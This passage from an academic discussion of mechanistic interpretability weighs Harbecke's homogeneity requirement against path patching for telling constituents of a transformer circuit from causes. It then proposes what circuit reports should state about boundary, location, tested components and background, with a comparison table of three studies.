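Harbecke replies that his method already excludes such comparisons, because it requires homogeneity, meaning that the two cases match in every other relevant respect. Suppose an experimenter acts on a dead end, like head E in the toy network, and the completion changes. By hypothesis E contributes nothing, and the phenomenon depends on its mechanism, so the intervention must also have changed a genuine constituent. The two runs then differ in more than E, and the method permits no conclusion. Harbecke concedes that nobody can check every possible confounder in a laboratory, so scientists can establish homogeneity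 only inductively.

In a transformer, this practical limit largely disappears. An experimenter can record every activation in both runs and confirm that nothing changed except the target and what depends on it. But the backup heads show that "in every other respect" needs a more precise definition, because removing the name movers also changes the activations of later heads. Harbecke's separate tests for each stage allow these changes, while path patching prevents them, so the two procedures can give very different values of Δ for the same head.

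The reply protects Harbecke's method from false conclusions if its premises hold. One premise is that the phenomenon has a constitutive regularity. Baumgartner and Casini object that one can always reject this premise without contradicting the data, and homogeneity does not answer their objection. Only the clause about parts distinguishes Harbecke's regularities from causal ones, so he too needs the boundary before the experiment starts.

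### What a circuit report should state

To judge whether a component is a constituent or a cause, a reader needs four pieces of information along with the measured effects:

- the boundary of the phenomenon, including where it begins and what counts as its input
- the reading of location, such as place on a chip, or layer and token position in the graph
- the components tested, and those left untested
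- the background held fixed, including the replacement values and whether other components were free to respond

The table reconstructs these for three of the studies. None of them states a boundary for the inclusion condition, so the first row gives the widest boundary that fits each experiment.

| | Wang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Yavuz's questions with an intermediate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
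| Boundary | from the embeddings to the final scores | from the input node to the output node | the model's work at the last token of the prompt |
| Location | head and token position | head or feed-forward unit, at no particular position | layer, neuron and last token |
| Tested | attention heads | connections between components | neurons that passed a preliminary screening |
| Background | average activations over sentences with three unrelated names; feed-forward units active | zero for every connection outside the set | normal activity at earlier tokens; later layers free to respond |

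A verdict can include this information and still be short. For example, a researcher might report that head 4.11, acting at the token after the first "John", is a constituent of GPT-2 small's choice of "Mary". The researcher would add that the choice runs from the embeddings to the final scores, that only attention heads were candidates, and that the comparison sentences contained three unrelated names. A reader who thinks the choice begins at layer 7 could then reclassify the head as a cause without repeating the experiment.
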